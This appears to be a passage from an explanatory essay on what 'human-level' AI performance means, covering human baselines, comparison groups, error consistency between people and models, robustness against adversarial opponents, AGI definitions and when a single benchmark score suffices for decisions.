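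One of the ten benchmarks, V*, had a published human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even though they gave people fewer answers to choose from. V* asks about small details in large images, and their participants couldn't zoom in. Neither figure is wrong, but a model that scored 80% would be far below human level by the published figure and far above it by theirs.

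Readers usually can't check for such differences. Of 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues examined, 52 gave no human baseline and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers with a human baseline to report the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. It asks those without one to explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against the full standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were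 missing from every report.

### A place in a named group

"Better than 90% of people" is a coherent claim only if it specifies which people. A system might translate Finnish into Korean better than 99.9% of adults, because almost none of them know both languages, but worse than every professional translator.

Google DeepMind researchers have chosen different groups of people to compare AI with. The "Levels of AGI" framework (2023) uses *skilled* adults. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The median of the second group would be a much lower bar for most specialised work, so "50th percentile" means something different in each.

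In games, the comparison group also has to include the right kinds of opponents, so a chess engine's rating from matches against other engines doesn't show how it ranks among human players.

### At least as good every time

Hardly anyone could meet this standard if it were taken literally, even when compared with themselves. Suppose a person has a 95% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and gets 95 right. On a second attempt, the chance of getting all of those 95 right again is 0.95⁹⁵, or about 0.8%.

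The standard makes sense only if it compares probabilities, so that on each item the system's chance of success must be at least as high as the person's. Estimating those chances requires many attempts at every item, which is easy for software but hard for people, because they remember the questions. Attempts by a group of similar people can replace one person's repeated attempts, but the comparison is then with the group.

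Whether a program is human-level can also depend on its opponents. Canaan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 and then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public. One team still beat it ten times in a row. The champions would presumably have done better against that team. If so, the program was worse than they were against at least one opponent.

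A system could meet even this standard and be more dangerous than a person, because the standard ignores how serious each error is.

### No serious error that people would avoid

This meaning is close to the "human robust" standard that three repaired Go programs failed to meet. To apply it, researchers must decide which errors are serious and who counts as competent.

Everyone makes mistakes, so the standard can't count only errors that no competent person would ever make. Even strong chess players make large mistakes at a rate of about 4%. A workable version might count an error against the system if at least 19 of 20 qualified people got the same case right.

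Ordinary testing gives weak evidence that such errors are absent. If a system makes no serious errors in 1,000 random cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 300 serious errors among 100,000 patients. Random games would also have been slow to reveal KataGo's weakness, because the ring positions that defeat it are rare. Researchers therefore have to search for failures deliberately, and if they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they searched.

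A system can also pass this test while doing little useful work. A diagnostic tool that refers every difficult case to a doctor may never make a serious error, but its average score could be far below the doctor's if referrals count as unanswered cases.

### The same errors as people

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers and people made quite different errors on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Error consistency, which measures shared failures beyond those expected by chance, averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

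Human and AI errors can overlap more on ordinary photographs. The table compares the person who scored the 5.1% error rate on ImageNet with GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the published error rate and the other two counts.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 1,352 | about 72 |
| Person wrong | about 46 | 30 |

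If the misses had been unrelated, the two would have shared about five. They shared 30, which gives an error consistency of about 0.3. Some of these shared misses may come from mistakes in the test, because when an official label is wrong, two correct answers are both marked as errors.

In Shankar and colleagues' study, the hardest images for people were still mostly different from the hardest for models. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while all 72 models got the same 27 wrong, 19 of which showed objects. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups.

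*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of equal scores with different errors. People and OpenAI's GPT-4o were shown photographs of the area around a person's eyes and asked which of four words described the emotion. GPT-4o did better than people on upright faces. When the faces were upside down, people did somewhat worse, while GPT-4o did worse than chance.

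The researchers then drew 500 groups of 200 people from a larger dataset, choosing each group to match GPT-4o's accuracy on upright faces. Even at equal accuracy, people's errors were spread over the three wrong words, while GPT-4o kept choosing the same one.

Strachan and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4o process the information in fundamentally different ways. But they compared 200 runs of one model with 200 different people, and one person who took the test 200 times without remembering it might also keep making the same mistakes. On upright faces, GPT-4o tended to confuse the same emotions that people did. The upside-down faces provide clearer evidence of a difference, because GPT-4o systematically read "threatening" as "scared", the mistake people were least likely to make.

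A model's repeated mistakes matter whatever their cause, because asking it again won't correct them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested for repeated mistakes in models that can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. On one set of maths problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Agreement among five runs of a model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

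In the most recent comparison with people, Kang and colleagues included models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The errors of the strongest models overlapped most with those of people who had time to study the image. The highest error consistency between a model and the majority of people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. This suggests that people still resemble each other more than models resemble them.

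Those two figures probably don't measure the same thing. In the condition that produced the 0.63, people were right 81% of the time, and on a typical question about 86% of them chose the most popular answer. That is probably too little agreement for an error consistency of 0.63. The figure more likely measures agreement on which of the two answers to choose, which would be 50% by chance. That would convert to an error consistency of about 0.3. If so, the study doesn't show that the best models' errors are any less typical than one person's.

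It does show that models and people still miss different questions. Each model got between 32 and 71 questions right that most people got wrong. For the stronger models, most of these were about details in large images, which people may not have been able to see on the screen.

Whether human-like errors are desirable depends on the use. A chess program for practice should make the mistakes a human opponent would, but the second reader of a mammogram should make different mistakes from the first.

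### Replacing a person in a role

A role includes more than the tasks in a benchmark, such as noticing that a request makes no sense, asking for missing information and dealing with the consequences of a mistake. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of separate mental abilities can't substitute for testing a system on the actual work before using it.

Cost also matters. Canaan and colleagues point out that replacing people with a "superhuman" program is impractical if running the program costs several times as much as hiring them. Conversely, an employer might replace a person with a less accurate system because it is much cheaper and its errors are easy to fix.

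A system can replace a person without being human-level in any of the other five senses, and one that beats a person on every test may still be unable to replace them. Showing that a system can replace someone requires a trial that counts supervision, corrections and work passed on to others.

Such trials often show that a system can take over part of a job. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, but radiologists still read every mammogram. A clinic might need fewer radiologists, even though the AI couldn't do any one radiologist's whole job.

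### How definitions of AGI combine uneven abilities

Definitions of AGI have to say what happens when a system is excellent at some things and poor at others. They give different answers.

In the "Levels of AGI" framework, as described in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Because these levels require performance on most tasks rather than all, a system could qualify despite failing completely at a few. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of breadth instead.

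*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it by adding up scores on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system that scored 5.7 out of 10 on every ability would also get 57%, but it would be useful for quite different things.

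The closer the total is to 100%, the less room it leaves for low individual scores, since only a system with full marks in all ten areas can reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish all ten scores, and they say the total doesn't directly predict automation.

Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with people on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and report the ten percentiles as a profile instead of adding them up. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter. It scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, and a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family.

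Suppose a system is better than nearly everyone at nine of ten equally weighted abilities and has none of the tenth. The four approaches would describe it as follows.

| Approach | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Levels of AGI | Could qualify as a high level of AGI, if the nine abilities cover "most tasks" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Nine very high percentiles and one at the bottom |
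| *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | Fails any level that requires the tenth ability |

Percentiles for separate abilities are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample. It beats at least half the sample on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them. Many of the others would score higher on at least one faculty than a system that was only just above the median on all ten.

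If human abilities were independent, almost 10% of people could outperform a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties in at least one of them. Abilities are correlated, so the real figure would be lower. But a system with ten median scores isn't equivalent to a median person, who is usually good at some things and bad at others.

### When a single number is enough

A single number is easy to produce and compare, and it can rank systems well. When Shankar and colleagues replaced ImageNet's usual accuracy measures with their own, the models' scores changed by several points but their order changed little. Elo ratings predict games between people about as well as more complicated methods do.

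In these successful cases, a single number compares models with other models or people with other people. It works best when the subjects fail in similar ways, which is the assumption most in doubt when comparing a person with a machine.

The assumption matters less when the gap between the error rates is large. Suppose a person is wrong in 10% of cases and a system in 1%. Switching to the system makes at most 1% of cases worse and at least 9% better, whichever cases each gets wrong. The system also does less total harm, unless its average error is at least ten times as harmful as the person's. If the system is instead wrong in 9% of cases, switching could make as many as 9% of cases worse, and the benefit disappears if the system's errors are even slightly more harmful on average.

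Averages also meet many users' needs. If a company processes a million similar invoices and each error costs about the same to correct, it should care mainly about the total number of errors and little about whether a human clerk would have made the same ones.

A single number is enough for a decision if all of the following are true:

- The test cases resemble the real ones, in similar proportions.
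- The people behind the baseline are the realistic alternative, and they worked under realistic conditions.
- Errors cost about the same, or the score weights them by cost.
- Nobody can profit by finding the system's weak points and steering it towards them.
- The gap is too large for chance or modest differences in the cases to reverse.

KataGo's lead over professionals easily meets the last condition but not the fourth.

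### What to report beside the score

When one of these conditions fails, researchers can often add the missing information with little extra work. If the mix of cases may change, they can report results by group. Shankar and colleagues recommend separate ImageNet scores for dogs, other animals and objects. For a game, researchers can report results against each kind of opponent, including opponents trained to beat the system. For medical advice, they might group results by how clearly the patient describes the problem.

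Smaller groups of items give less certain results. A score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2 points on 1,000 items, but about 6 points on 100 items. Researchers should also choose the groups before they see the results, or they may pick ones that show a favorable difference only by chance.

Four counts like those in the GoogLeNet table are enough to show how errors overlap. Anyone can use them to calculate both scores, the error consistency, and how often at least one of the two, the person or the system, was right, which was 98% of the time in that case. Comparing the system's errors with those of several people, and those people's errors with one another's, would show whether the system differs from people more than they differ from each other.

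If some errors matter more than others, experts can grade them by severity without knowing whether a person or the system made them. A single radiologist did this in Plesner and colleagues' study of chest X-rays.
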